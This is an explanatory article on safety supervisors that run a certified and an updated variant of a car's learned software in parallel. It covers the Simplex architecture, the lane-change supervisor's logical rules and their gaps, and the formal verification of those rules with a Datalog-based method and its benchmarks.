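# Safety supervisors that run certified and updated variants of learned components in parallel

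## Why run an old and a new version of the same software side by side?

A safety supervisor is a small program that sits between a machine's decision-making software and its brakes, motors or valves, and controls which commands get through. One proposal for machines whose software keeps changing is to have such a supervisor choose between two versions of the same component, an old one that has passed safety approval and a newer one that has not. Both versions run and output a next action, and the supervisor forwards one of the two. The reason for accepting the extra computing power and another part that can fail is that safety approval takes much longer than changing the software.

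Suppose a car's perception software has a known fault. This software turns camera images and radar or laser echoes into a description of the surroundings, such as a lorry 60 metres ahead, a lane marking on the left, or a cyclist moving at a certain speed. The software that plans the route and works the pedals relies on that description and usually has no other information about the road. If the perception software misses the lorry, the planning software can plan a path through it.

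Suppose that this car sometimes fails to report a lorry lying on its side. The manufacturer has found the fault, collected pictures of overturned vehicles and trained a new version that reports them. Approval will take months, and until then every car of this type will drive with a known fault. Sending out the new version today would remove the fault, but nobody has yet established that the new version still detects everything the old one did.

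### Why a change can void an approval

Certification is the formal approval that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor grants it based on evidence such as hazard analyses, design records and test results. A structured argument, which engineers call a safety argument or an assurance case, connects this evidence. Reich et al. describe its purpose as explaining convincingly why the evidence supports the claim of safety.

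That evidence describes one version of the software, so after a change, some of the tests and analyses no longer describe the program running in the car. Someone has to work out which parts of the argument still hold, and regulators can require a new approval. *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, by de la Vara, Nair and colleagues, describes having to rebuild the body of evidence after a change as a major problem, on top of the usual cost and delay of compliance. According to Reich et al., traditional approaches such as ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assume that developers can produce all the evidence at design time. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly argues that current certification takes too little account of software changes in systems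 that change constantly.

All of this gets harder with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Modern perception software relies heavily on one kind of learned component, the neural network. A programmer who edits one function in ordinary code can often trace what depends on it and repeat only the affected tests. Retraining a network, however, can change all its internal numbers at once. A model that has learned to recognise overturned lorries may have become slightly worse at recognising pedestrians with umbrellas, and inspecting the changed numbers will rarely reveal this.

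Learned components may also change more often, because systems in service can gather the data on which the next version trains (*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, 2019). The old version can also fail. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which neural networks fail in service: objects appear that were not in the training data, attackers make tiny changes to an input that produce a confident wrong answer, and response times vary a lot.

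*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares two policies for upgrading embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a physical body such as a robot's. One policy installed every upgrade. The other screened each upgrade, tried it in isolation and then on live inputs, and could return to the previous version. Over six rounds of upgrades, the rate of unsafe activations under the first policy reached 100% in the fourth round, while the second policy had none. The researchers chose how many faulty upgrades to include, so the 100% figure doesn't predict what would happen in a real fleet of cars. In a separate and more informative test, the screening step stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. Because a quarter of the faulty upgrades passed this check before installation, there is reason to monitor a new version while it runs, whatever checks came first.

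### Two variants and a supervisor

In 2020, a group of computer scientists proposed a compromise between waiting and installing the new version, in which the approved version, or certified variant, runs in parallel with the newer one, or updated variant. *A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues, 2021) develops the proposal for a lane-change assistant. Each variant produces a suggestion, which is an action for the current moment, and an explication, which is a set of facts in a logical language that justify the suggestion. A supervisor compares the variants' outputs using a set of rules small enough for a computer to verify automatically, and forwards one action to the car. If the variants run together for long enough without a discrepancy, the updated variant can be promoted, meaning that it gains certified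 status on the basis of that record.

Most parts of this scheme are old. Two lines of earlier work lead up to it, one in the control of physical machines and one in ordinary software.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that operators could upgrade control software without stopping the machine. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) opens with an example of a factory that needed it. A research department had improved a process and shown the gains on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

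Systems that had to be reliable usually ran copies of the same software on several computers and used the majority result. The copies share every design error, so this protects against hardware failures and little else. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If an operator upgrades one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, however good it is. If the operator upgrades two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the old one.

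Sha and colleagues dropped the requirement for identical outputs. Two controllers can steer a machine differently and both be acceptable, provided that each meets the same stated requirements. They compare this to an aeroplane's oxygen masks, which are inferior to a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. The check is therefore whether the machine under control has stayed within its safe operating limits.

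Simplex puts this into practice with three parts. A capable controller does the job well but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to trust, and may do little more than stop the machine. A decision module, or safety monitor, watches the machine and chooses which controller runs it. Normally this is the capable controller. When the monitor detects danger, it switches to the safe controller, and it can switch back once the danger passes.

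Timing the switch is hard because the monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. For example, a safe controller balancing an upright pole on a motor-driven arm can bring the pole back to balance from some combinations of angle and speed but not others. Control engineers call the recoverable combinations the region of attraction. For a simple machine, they can find a function $V(x)$ of its state $x$ that keeps falling towards its minimum at the balance point while the safe controller is in charge. If that holds at every state with $V(x) \le c$, apart from the balance point itself, and those states form a bounded region around it, then the safe controller can recover from anywhere in the region. The monitor leaves the capable controller in charge inside this region and switches to the safe controller before the state leaves it. As Nesti and colleagues note, this method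 always yields a subset of the true region of attraction, so it errs on the side of switching too early.

The capable controller can contain many mistakes without endangering the machine, as long as the monitor and the safe controller work and the model of the machine is correct. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

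Simplex also included a procedure for replacing a running component. The system creates the new unit and feeds it live inputs and any state information it needs, but sends its output only to the monitoring software. Once that output has settled, the system turns the old unit off and the new one on. Running a new version on live inputs without letting it act is now called shadow mode. Simplex did this because a controller that takes over as soon as it starts can jolt the machine, so the new one needs time to catch up with the physical process. The procedure did not test whether the new software could be trusted. Simplex relied on the safe controller to protect against bad software, both before and after the switch.

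Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum controlled by a personal computer. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making semiconductors.

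Danger is easy to recognise in a pendulum because sensors measure its angle and speed directly, and a formula can define which values are dangerous. The car with the faulty perception software has no such direct measurement, since its main source of information about the lorry is the component that failed to detect it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* discusses a similar safety switch for learned models, which replaces a bad output with a fixed safe value or the last good output, and states that the method assumes somebody can detect the bad output. Nesti and colleagues have used Simplex around neural networks, on a pendulum and a small rover, but the monitor still needs a reliable way to recognise danger.

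### Two releases of ordinary software

Programmers who wanted safer updates for servers and desktop programs could keep the old release as a backup or compare the new one against it. Kharchenko, Popov and Romanovsky (2004), in *On Dependability of Composite Web Services with Components Upgraded Online*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Brian Randell, who suggested in 1975 that earlier releases of a program could act as backups for the current one.

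Cook and Dage (1999), in *Highly Reliable Upgrading of Components*, ran several versions of a component in parallel and had the user specify formally which inputs each version should handle. The system then used the output of the version responsible for the current input. This works when the user can describe the inputs in advance. It would not help the car much, because the car can tell whether a scene contains an overturned lorry only after perception has processed the scene.

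Mx, a system from Imperial College London, needs no such description. It runs the old and new versions of a Linux program together and, when they diverge, selects the behaviour of the more reliable one. Mx detects divergence by comparing the requests each version makes to the operating system. If one version crashes, Mx restores it to its last checkpoint, runs the other version's code to get past the faulty section, and then returns it to its own code.

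One of the test cases for Mx was a bug in the web server Lighttpd. In April 2009 a one-line change corrected a calculation but also made the server crash under certain settings. The developers fixed the crash about a year later. Until then, users could get the newer features only by accepting the bug. Mx ran the old and new versions side by side and kept both running when the bug was triggered.

Lighttpd also shows that comparing versions on routine inputs may reveal little. When researchers ran the standard tests on 164 successive revisions, about 95% of the revisions, including the one that introduced the crash, did not change the pattern of system requests.

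Mx suits services where staying up matters more than strict correctness. If the versions diverge and neither has crashed, Mx drops one of them, by default the old one. In a car, this default would give control to the unapproved software just when its output was in doubt.

In *MonDe*, Cook and Orso (2005) proposed a more cautious arrangement. The new version runs at the customer's site on real work, but an arbiter intercepts its effects so that it cannot influence the system. The arbiter compares the two versions' results and reports to the developers. Cook and Orso also noted that it matters where the results are compared. Suppose one function strips the spaces from text and another converts it to lower case, and an update moves both jobs into the first. The final result is the same, but a monitor that compares only the first function's output will report an error whenever the text contains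 a capital letter. The lane-change scheme compares the variants' proposed actions and the reasons for them, which should avoid some false alarms of this kind.

Kharchenko and colleagues went further and used the parallel run to decide when the new release should take over. The old release keeps serving users while the new one handles the same requests, and each comparison adds evidence about the new one's quality. They suggest assessing this evidence with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior estimate of reliability and revises it with every observed success or failure. The service switches to the new release when confidence in it is high enough. The idea of building trust in new software by running it in operation alongside its predecessor is therefore at least sixteen years older than the 2020 proposal.

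### What the scheme adds

Kharchenko and colleagues use the old release to check whether the new one is correct. That is reasonable when the old release is nearly always right, but people write updates because the old version is wrong somewhere. If the certified variant proposes moving left and the updated variant proposes staying in lane, a plain comparison shows only that they disagree, not whether the update fixed a mistake or introduced one.

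The explications allow the supervisor to locate a contradiction between the variants and apply a rule to it, for example when the updated variant reports an obstacle in the left lane and the certified variant reports that lane as free. None of the earlier designs required a version to give reasons in a form that another program could reason about. These reasons are only as good as the perception behind them, so if a variant fails to detect a lorry, its explication for driving on will still be consistent.

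Bromberger and colleagues also want a long period without discrepancies to count towards safety certification. This is a much bigger claim than a web service provider needs to make, since the provider can switch to a new release once it feels confident in it. The proposal also fits poorly with standards that expect the evidence before deployment. The wider research programme is still working on the problem. Perspicuous Computing's *C3* project aims to get new variants into the field quickly without adding safety risks, and its topics include continuous certification.

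The absence of discrepancies is an awkward test. An updated variant that has learned to see overturned lorries should disagree with the certified variant whenever one appears, so the test, applied strictly, would penalise it for the improvement that justified the update. If no overturned lorry appears during the trial, the two variants may agree throughout, and the updated one will pass without anyone having seen the fix work on the road.

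## How does the supervisor choose which action to forward?

Two versions of a car's perception software sometimes give different answers about the same stretch of motorway, and the car has a fraction of a second to act on one of them. In the 2021 lane-change assistant, the supervisor uses logical rules to remove actions that look unsafe, then selects from the rest by a fixed order of preference. The stated aim is to find actions that are safe according to every variant, but the published rules are more permissive and in some situations let a single variant's output decide.

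### What the supervisor receives

The supervisor works in a loop. *A4*, a project page from TRR 248, the German research centre behind the scheme, describes a supervisor that reads data, analyses them and reacts several times per second. Each pass through this loop is one time step of the lane-change assistant.

At the start of the step, sensors capture the traffic around the car. The variants use different sensors, such as video cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A camera and a lidar can give different distances to the same lorry even when both variants work as designed. This makes disagreements harder to interpret, since some will come from the sensors rather than the software update.

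Each variant then sorts the available actions into safe and unsafe ones. An action here combines a choice of lane with a choice of speed, for example slowing down while moving into the left lane. The variant sends the supervisor the actions it suggests, together with its explication. In the lane-change assistant, the facts in an explication cover:

- which lanes are safe or unsafe to use with which action
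- the car's own position and speed
- the distance to other vehicles in front and behind
- the speed of those vehicles

Every fact includes the name of the variant that reported it. If the certified variant reports a lorry 30 metres ahead and the updated variant reports the same lorry at 15 metres, the supervisor holds two separate facts that do not logically contradict each other. The difference affects the decision only if a rule uses it. The variants also report the car's own speed, and these reports can differ too.

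### The printed rules

In 2021 the researchers printed six of the assistant's rules as an illustration, but the complete rule sets are much larger. *A Sorted Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues, 2022) tested lane-change problems of 137 to 154 clauses each, where a clause is one rule or one fact.

Each rule is an "if … then" statement. In the simplified versions below, $v$ stands for either variant, $c$ for the certified variant, $u$ for the updated variant and $a$ for an action. The simplest rule excludes an action for any variant that labels it unsafe:

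$$\text{Unsafe}(v,a) \rightarrow \text{Excluded}(v,a)$$

Each exclusion applies to one action from one variant. If the updated variant labels a move to the left as unsafe, the supervisor cannot forward that move as the updated variant's suggestion. It can still forward that move as the certified variant's suggestion, unless another rule excludes that too.

Only one of the six rules lets one variant's output exclude the other's suggestion:

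$$\text{Unsafe}(c,a) \rightarrow \text{Excluded}(u,a)$$

With this rule, the supervisor removes any action that the certified variant labels unsafe, which is called the certified veto. None of the printed rules gives the updated variant the same power over the certified one.

A variant can also lose a suggestion because of its own figures. When a variant suggests an action and labels it safe, the supervisor checks that label against the distances that the same variant reports. If another vehicle is too close, the supervisor treats the suggestion as disproved and excludes it for that variant:

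$$\text{Disproved}(v,a) \rightarrow \text{Excluded}(v,a)$$

Two more rules turn "too close in front" and "too close behind" into a disproof. The last one supplies the arithmetic for a single situation, in which the car slows down while moving into the left lane. Let $s$ be the car's present speed and $d$ the reported distance to the vehicle ahead in the left lane. Slowing down reduces the speed by 1, and the rule disproves the suggestion if

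$$s - 1 > d.$$

At a speed of 20, the car would be doing 19 after slowing down. The reported distance must be at least 19 to pass the check, so a distance of 15 fails and a distance of 30 passes.

The rule can compare a speed with a distance because a speed is the distance that the car covers in one unit of time. The printed rule has no units. If they are metres and seconds, the rule rejects the lane change when the car, at its reduced speed, would cover the whole gap within one second.

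This test is crude because its arithmetic ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead, even though the rule applies only if the variant has reported that speed. A lorry keeping up with the traffic and a stationary lorry therefore give the same result, although the stationary one is far more dangerous. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. That is about 23 metres from 19 metres per second and about 95 metres from 39 metres per second, but the rule accepts gaps of 19 and 39 metres at those speeds. Other rules in the complete set may take the speed of the vehicle ahead into account.

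The check compares a variant's label with the same variant's figures, so it can catch a label that doesn't match the figures but not an error in the reported distances. Better arithmetic would not correct such an error.

### The order of choice

After applying the exclusions, the supervisor forwards a remaining suggestion from the updated variant if there is one. Otherwise, it forwards a remaining suggestion from the certified variant. If the rules have excluded all actions, it uses the emergency action, which for a car might be braking to a standstill.

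The supervisor tries the updated variant first, even though it is unapproved. In the reverse order, the updated variant would act only when the certified variant had nothing acceptable to suggest, and the car would get little benefit from the update. Trying the updated variant first is tolerable because it cannot choose an action that the certified variant has labelled unsafe.

Simplex also uses the unverified software by default, but its monitor switches to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. The published lane-change rules include no calculation of whether the emergency action will still work when the supervisor needs it.

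### One lane change, several outcomes

Suppose the car is travelling at a speed of 20 in the right lane, with no vehicle close behind. Each variant suggests a single action, slowing down and moving left, and labels it safe.

If both variants report a distance of 30 to the next vehicle in the left lane, both suggestions pass the check and the supervisor forwards the updated variant's. If both report 15, both suggestions fail, so the supervisor uses the emergency action.

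Now suppose that the certified variant reports 30 and the updated variant reports 15. The check excludes the updated variant's suggested move because that variant's figures contradict its label. The certified variant's suggestion passes, so the supervisor forwards it and the car moves left, even though the updated variant has reported a vehicle 15 metres ahead in that lane. The result would be the same if the updated variant had labelled the move unsafe, because that label would exclude only that variant's suggestion.

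If the distances are swapped, so that the certified variant reports 15 and the updated variant 30, the outcome depends on the certified variant's label. It should label the move unsafe at such a short distance. If it does, the veto removes the action for both variants, and the emergency action follows. But if the certified variant labels the move safe despite the short distance, the check disproves only that variant's suggestion. The veto responds to unsafe labels, not to disproofs, so the updated variant's suggestion survives and the car moves left.

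The certified variant has reported the same distance in both cases, so this looks like a gap in the printed rules. One more rule would close it:

$$\text{Disproved}(c,a) \rightarrow \text{Excluded}(u,a)$$

In real traffic, a variant would often suggest more than one action. Suppose that in the case where the updated variant reported 15, it also suggests staying in the right lane, and no rule excludes that. The supervisor then forwards the instruction to stay, because it tries all of the updated variant's surviving suggestions before any of the certified variant's. The disputed move reaches the car only when the updated variant has no other suggestion left. This order partly makes up for the updated variant's lack of a veto.

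A variant may also report nothing for an action, for example because it has crashed or missed its deadline. If the updated variant reports nothing and the certified variant reports 30, the supervisor forwards the certified variant's suggestion and the car behaves as it did before the update, which seems reasonable. If instead the certified variant reports nothing and the updated variant reports 30, no printed rule excludes the action, and the car acts on unapproved software alone. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for keeping the certified variant in the car, since its veto protects the car only while it is working.

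The updated variant may also report only some of the information the check needs. Suppose it labels the move safe but reports no vehicle in the left lane. The check then has no distance to compare and cannot disprove the suggestion. This is the right result if the lane is empty, but the result is the same if the variant has failed to detect a lorry lying on its side there. Requiring a distance for every suggestion would not solve the problem, because an empty lane has no vehicle to measure. The supervisor could require a report that the lane is clear for, say, 100 metres, but a variant that missed the lorry might well send that report too.

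### How far the rules fall short of agreement

The researchers gave the supervisor two tasks: to check whether the variants have supplied enough evidence to treat actions as safe, and to find the actions that all variants label safe. The second task amounts to the agreement rule, but the printed rules do not implement it. In the example, the car moved left because one variant supported the move, even when the other had labelled it unsafe, reported a distance that disproved its safety, or reported nothing.

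The rules are also looser than the first task suggests. In the accompanying description, a suggestion is disproved when the variant fails to prove it safe, but the printed rules require distances that show a vehicle is too close. If a variant sends a suggestion with no label and no distances, it has not proved the suggestion safe, yet none of the six rules would exclude the suggestion unless the certified variant had labelled the same action unsafe.

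The logical language is part of the reason. Its rules draw conclusions from facts that are present and cannot directly express a condition such as "if the certified variant has reported nothing". The 2020 proposal had a similar restriction, accepted for efficiency, and suggested extra rules to pick out contradictory combinations of facts. A missing report would need a different remedy, such as a small program that runs before the rules and adds an unsafe label for every action that a variant has failed to classify by the deadline. The veto would then cover a certified variant that has crashed, with no change to the rules, but engineers would also have to verify the extra program.

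The later version of the supervisor deals with part of the problem because it must either prove or disprove every suggested action. Bromberger and colleagues checked this requirement, among other properties, for all potential inputs, whereas the 2021 lane-change tests simulated the supervisor on some real-world instances. Automatic checking had shown that an earlier prototype did not always return a result. The requirement does not settle whether disproving one variant's suggestion should also exclude the other's.

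The unequal treatment of the two variants is at least partly deliberate, because the researchers state that an unsafe label from the certified variant excludes an action for all variants. There is a good argument for not giving the updated variant the same power. Suppose a bad update labels every action unsafe. If those labels also applied to the certified variant, the car would use its emergency action at every time step, and braking to a standstill on a motorway for no reason is dangerous. Under the printed rules, the same update only returns control to the certified variant.

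The argument against it comes from the cases that justify an update. Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the car's lane and a van is following close behind. The certified variant fails to detect the lorry. It labels driving on as safe and, because of the van, labels slowing down as unsafe. The updated variant detects the lorry, labels driving on as unsafe and suggests only slowing down.

The certified variant vetoes slowing down. The updated variant has no other suggestion, so the supervisor forwards the certified variant's suggestion to drive on. The car hits the lorry because of the fault that the update was meant to fix. Under the agreement rule, each variant would have blocked the other's suggestion and the supervisor would have used the emergency action. Hard braking might still have led to a collision with the van, but probably a less severe one. Without the van, the certified variant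 would not have vetoed slowing down, and under the printed rules the supervisor would have forwarded the updated variant's suggestion.

Under the 2020 proposal, the supervisor could also respond to a disagreement by using the components' earlier behaviour to work out which is probably faulty, or by having the car carry out small experiments to reduce the uncertainty. None of the six rules uses a variant's past record, so an updated variant that has been right about every lorry for a year is given no more weight against the certified variant than one installed that morning.

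The researchers printed only some of the rules, so the complete set may contain others that bring the supervisor closer to agreement. knowsys' *Evaluation data and software*, the public code repository for the 2021 work, provides the lane-change problems under names such as "lc_e1" and a program that can list every fact that follows from the rules. To test this, someone could enter a scene in which the certified variant suggests a move that the updated variant labels unsafe, then check whether the rules exclude that move for the certified variant.

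The supervisor falls back on the certified variant's suggestions only after considering the updated variant's, which gives some reason to expect that it can forward them without a safe label from the updated variant. If every forwarded action needed a safe label from both variants, the fallback would help only when the updated variant had labelled an action safe without suggesting it.

### Nine combinations

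Each of the two variants can label an action safe, label it unsafe or be silent, which gives nine combinations. The table below shows whether the supervisor may forward the action in each one. "Safe" means that the variant suggests the action, labels it safe and reports distances that pass the check. "Silent" means that the variant neither suggests nor labels the action. The last column combines the six printed rules with the order of choice.

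The agreement rule allows the action in one of the nine combinations, and the printed rules allow it in four. The certified veto, as a general rule, leaves one combination undecided, so a designer has to choose whether a silent certified variant blocks the action. Under the printed rules, it does not. In the last column, a disproved suggestion has the same effect as silence because it is dropped for its own variant and does not affect the other variant's suggestion.

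| Certified variant | Updated variant | Agreement rule | Certified veto | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe | Unsafe | No | Yes | Yes, if no other suggestion from the updated variant survives |
| Safe | Silent | No | Yes | Yes, if no other suggestion from the updated variant survives |
| Unsafe | Safe | No | No | No |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | No | No | No |
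| Unsafe | Silent | No | No | No |
| Silent | Safe | No | Only if silence does not count as a veto | Yes |
| Silent | Unsafe | No | No | No |
| Silent | Silent | No | No | No |

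## How can the supervisor's own rules be checked?

The supervisor lets unapproved software act on the road, so an error in its rules can endanger the car however good the variants are. Engineers could test the rules on recorded traffic, but distances and speeds can take infinitely many values, and a rule may go wrong at only one of them. A computer can instead prove properties of the rules. TRR 248 hoped to replace testing with this kind of verification and to run the verified rules themselves in the car, so that nobody would have to rewrite them as ordinary code and perhaps introduce a mistake.

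### Rules, facts and comparisons

The researchers write the rules in SupERLog, short for Supervisor Effective Reasoning Logics. A fact states that something holds for particular things or numbers, for example that the engine is turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute. A rule's conditions can combine such facts with numerical comparisons, and its conclusion is another fact. Rules can contain variables, which stand for any value, and comparisons can add and subtract numbers.

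An engineer checks a set of rules by stating a property and using a program to determine whether the rules imply it. The property may concern every value, such as "the controller computes an ignition timing for every engine speed", or the existence of at least one, such as "there is an action that the updated variant suggests and the certified variant contradicts".

No program can determine, for every set of SupERLog rules, whether a given fact follows from them, so logicians call the problem undecidable. This is because of rules like "if the counter can reach $x$, it can also reach $x+1$". A few such rules can imitate any computer program, using the numbers as its memory. A tool that could always determine whether a fact follows from the rules could therefore predict whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

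Bromberger and colleagues avoid this by allowing comparisons only between a variable and a fixed whole number, as in $x \le 100$. With that restriction, a program can always reach a yes-or-no answer. The restriction is hard to relax, because allowing comparisons between a number and the difference of two variables, as in $x - y \le 5$, makes the problem undecidable again.

The lane-change rule that tests whether $s - 1 > d$ breaks the restriction, since the speed $s$ and the distance $d$ are both variables. The 2021 tool still accepts the rule because each lane-change problem supplies the speed as a known number. If the speed is 20, the comparison becomes $19 > d$, which the restriction allows.

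### Four numbers in place of infinitely many

The researchers' method, the Datalog hammer, turns rules with arithmetic into rules without any. Datalog is a simple rule language from database research, and programs called rule engines can quickly apply its rules to many facts. The word "hammer" alludes to Sledgehammer, a tool that translates problems from the proof assistant Isabelle into a simpler logic for automatic provers.

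A small example from 2021 has a single variable, $x$, and two made-up properties, P and Q. It has three rules:

- Every number up to and including 1 has P.
- No number above 1 has P.
- Every number from 0 to 2 that has P also has Q.

The task is to find out whether every number from 0 to 1 must have Q, and whether every number from 0 to 2 must have it.

The hammer first collects the thresholds in the rules, which are 0, 1 and 2, and uses them to divide the number line into four intervals: below 0, from 0 to 1, above 1 up to 2, and above 2. Every comparison in the rules has the same result for all numbers in an interval. For instance, 0.3 and 0.8 are both at least 0 and at most 1. The rules therefore imply the same things about both numbers, so a single test point can represent the whole interval. Bromberger and colleagues pick −1, 0, 2 and 3.

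Next, the hammer works out every comparison for these four numbers and stores the true ones as facts. "0 is at most 1" becomes an entry in a list, much like "Anna is Ben's sister" in a family database. The rules now look up these entries, so the rule engine needs no arithmetic. It applies the rules until nothing new follows, with this result:

| Interval | Test point | True comparisons | Follows: P | Follows: Q |
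|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −1 | $x \le 1$, $x \le 2$ | Yes | No |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | $x \ge 0$, $x \le 1$, $x \le 2$ | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 2 | $x \ge 0$, $x > 1$, $x \le 2$ | No | No |
| Above 2 | 3 | $x \ge 0$, $x > 1$ | No | No |

The range from 0 to 1 has one test point, 0, and Q follows for it, so every number in that range must have Q. The range from 0 to 2 also contains the test point 2, for which Q does not follow, so the second statement fails. The engineer also learns that the failure is above 1.

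Real rules have more variables, up to nine in the lane-change problems. Those problems also have at least 15 test points, so writing out a copy of each rule for every combination of test points would mean $15^9$, or about 38 billion, copies of one rule. The hammer instead keeps each rule as it is and adds only the facts about comparisons, which involve few variables at a time. It does write out the property under test for every combination, but in the 2021 problems with properties about every value, those properties had at most three variables. Even so, one problem grew from 26 kilobytes to about 20 megabytes.

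### The engine controller and the benchmarks

Besides the lane-change assistant, the researchers tested the method on the control unit of the LSJ Ecotec, a supercharged car engine from General Motors. The unit measures engine speed and the pressure and temperature of the incoming air. It looks up basic ignition and injection timings in a table, then corrects them for temperature. For example, when the incoming air is hotter than about 80 °C, the unit ignites the fuel later, because fuel that burns too soon can damage the engine. The properties here concern the computed settings, not disagreements between variants, so this case tests the proof method but not the update scheme. The case also leaves out a later correction that the real unit makes when a sensor detects knocking.

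In a simplified version from 2022, a table gives the ignition timing for four bands of engine speed between 0 and 8,000 revolutions per minute. The property to check is that every speed in this range has a timing. Six test points are enough: one below 0, one in each band, and one for 8,000 and above. If a programmer had written "above 2,000" where the second band should begin at "2,000 or above", the engine would have no ignition timing at exactly 2,000 revolutions per minute. Random tests could easily miss this, but the hammer would make 2,000 an interval of its own and find the gap.

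The 2021 benchmark had eight lane-change and eight engine-control problems, each with a 40-minute limit. Half of the sixteen statements to be checked were true and half were false. Bromberger and colleagues compared their tool with Vampire (a general theorem prover), Spacer (a solver for if-then rules with arithmetic), and Z3 and CVC4 (two general-purpose solvers for logic with arithmetic).

| Tool | Lane-change problems solved | Time for each | Engine-control problems solved | Time for each |
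|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog hammer with rule engine | 8 of 8 | 0.2 s | 8 of 8 | 1.0 to 22.6 s |
| Vampire | 8 of 8 | Under 0.1 s | 6 of 8 | 0.5 to 526.5 s |
| Spacer | 4 of 8 | Up to 0.1 s | 2 of 8 | 0.1 s |
| Z3 | 3 of 8 | Under 0.1 s | 4 of 8 | 2.4 to 209.7 s |
| CVC4 | 3 of 8 | Up to 0.1 s | 4 of 8 | 0.1 to 0.4 s |

Vampire received the problems after the hammer had translated them, so its results also reflect the quality of the translation. Spacer solved every problem that its input format could express, but the format cannot state that a property holds for every value, which ruled out ten problems.

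Z3 and CVC4 each proved seven of the eight true statements and refuted none of the false ones. Failing to refute false statements is a serious weakness for this job, because a bug in a supervisor makes some desired property false. If the solver runs for 40 minutes without an answer, the engineer can't tell whether the supervisor has a bug or the proof is difficult. The comparison somewhat favours the hammer, since all the problems came from its developers' own two cases. They searched public collections for suitable problems and found none.

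In 2022, Bromberger and colleagues changed the hammer to use separate test points for each quantity. The first version applied every threshold to every number, so it also split the range of engine speeds at thresholds meant for ignition timings. This change reduced the largest set of test points in one engine-control problem from 2,144 to 486 and shortened the run time for another problem from 31.9 seconds to 0.1 seconds. The new version also handles variables that can only be whole numbers.

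The hammer solved all 27 problems in the enlarged benchmark, taking at most 50.1 seconds on each, but it wasn't always the fastest tool. On four new lane-change problems about whether some value exists, its usual rule engine needed 32.5 to 42.8 seconds, while Vampire needed at most 0.1 seconds with the hammer's translation. The rule engine was probably slower because it derives everything that follows from the rules, including facts irrelevant to the question.

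### One traffic scene or all of them

The 2021 lane-change verification checked the rules only in individual traffic scenes. Each problem fixed the facts for one scene, and the tool worked out what the rules implied there. In two of four scenes, the certified variant contradicted an action that the updated variant had suggested. In one of another four, the rules excluded every action and the car needed its emergency action. The supervisor makes the same kind of deduction at every time step on the road, and a correct answer for one scene doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next. The engine-control proofs were already broader in 2021, since some of them covered all possible sensor values.

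The lane-change problems added in 2022 cover all possible inputs. They require the supervisor to prove or disprove every suggested action, and never to do both for the same input. Each problem took between 32 and 49 seconds, and the largest property covered 1,259,712 combinations of test points.

This kind of checking had already exposed faults while the researchers were developing the supervisor. A prototype sometimes returned no result, declared some actions both safe and unsafe, and declared actions safe that would lead to collisions. The researchers corrected the faults and now describe the supervisor as fully verified.

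"All potential inputs" means every input that the formal model can represent. The 2022 version can compare several variables only if all but one take values from a finite list. An engineer who wants to check $s - 1 > d$ for every possible distance therefore has to restrict the speed to such a list, perhaps whole numbers up to 60. A real car may be travelling at 19.5, so other software has to round the speed. If it rounds down, the supervisor will accept gaps that the rule was meant to reject.

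A "fully verified" supervisor has also been checked only against the properties that somebody thought to state. The printed lane-change rules, for example, can let through a move that is unsafe according to the certified variant's distances. A supervisor with this gap could still give every suggestion exactly one verdict and pass both checks described above. To expose the gap, an engineer would have to add a property such as "the supervisor never forwards an action that is unsafe according to either variant's figures".

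### What a proof leaves out

The proofs assume that the reported facts are correct, so they don't cover the case where both variants miss a lorry. They also don't limit how long a decision takes, so a rule set that always produces a decision may produce it too late. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 6 metres in the 0.2 seconds that the 2021 tool needed for one scene. The 2022 version needed less than 0.1 seconds for the same scenes. The proofs that take half a minute don't add to this delay, because engineers run them before releasing the software. The scene timings come from a server and a desktop processor. An assessor would want an upper limit for the slowest possible case on the car's own computer, which neither benchmark provides.

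Logical checks of the rules cannot rule out hardware faults. A damaged memory cell can alter a stored rule, and if the supervisor shares a power supply with the variants, one electrical fault can stop all of them.

The supervisor also needs ordinary code around the rules to turn each variant's output into facts and pass the chosen command to the brakes. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which draws on ten years of work on verified cryptographic software, reports repeated bugs in the unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components had none. Developers and users often found these bugs through testing and manual review. Given this experience, TRR 248's hope of replacing testing with verification looks too ambitious for the whole supervisor, even if it is reasonable for the rules.

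The hammer is another unverified component. Its designers proved on paper that the method is correct, but a programming error could still make the tool translate a problem wrongly. In 2022 they were still planning to have it output a proof of each translation. Spacer, Z3 and CVC4 provide a partial cross-check because they solve the problems without the hammer, and the published results show no conflict. This cross-check does not cover false statements about every value, because Spacer cannot express them and Z3 and CVC4 never refuted one.

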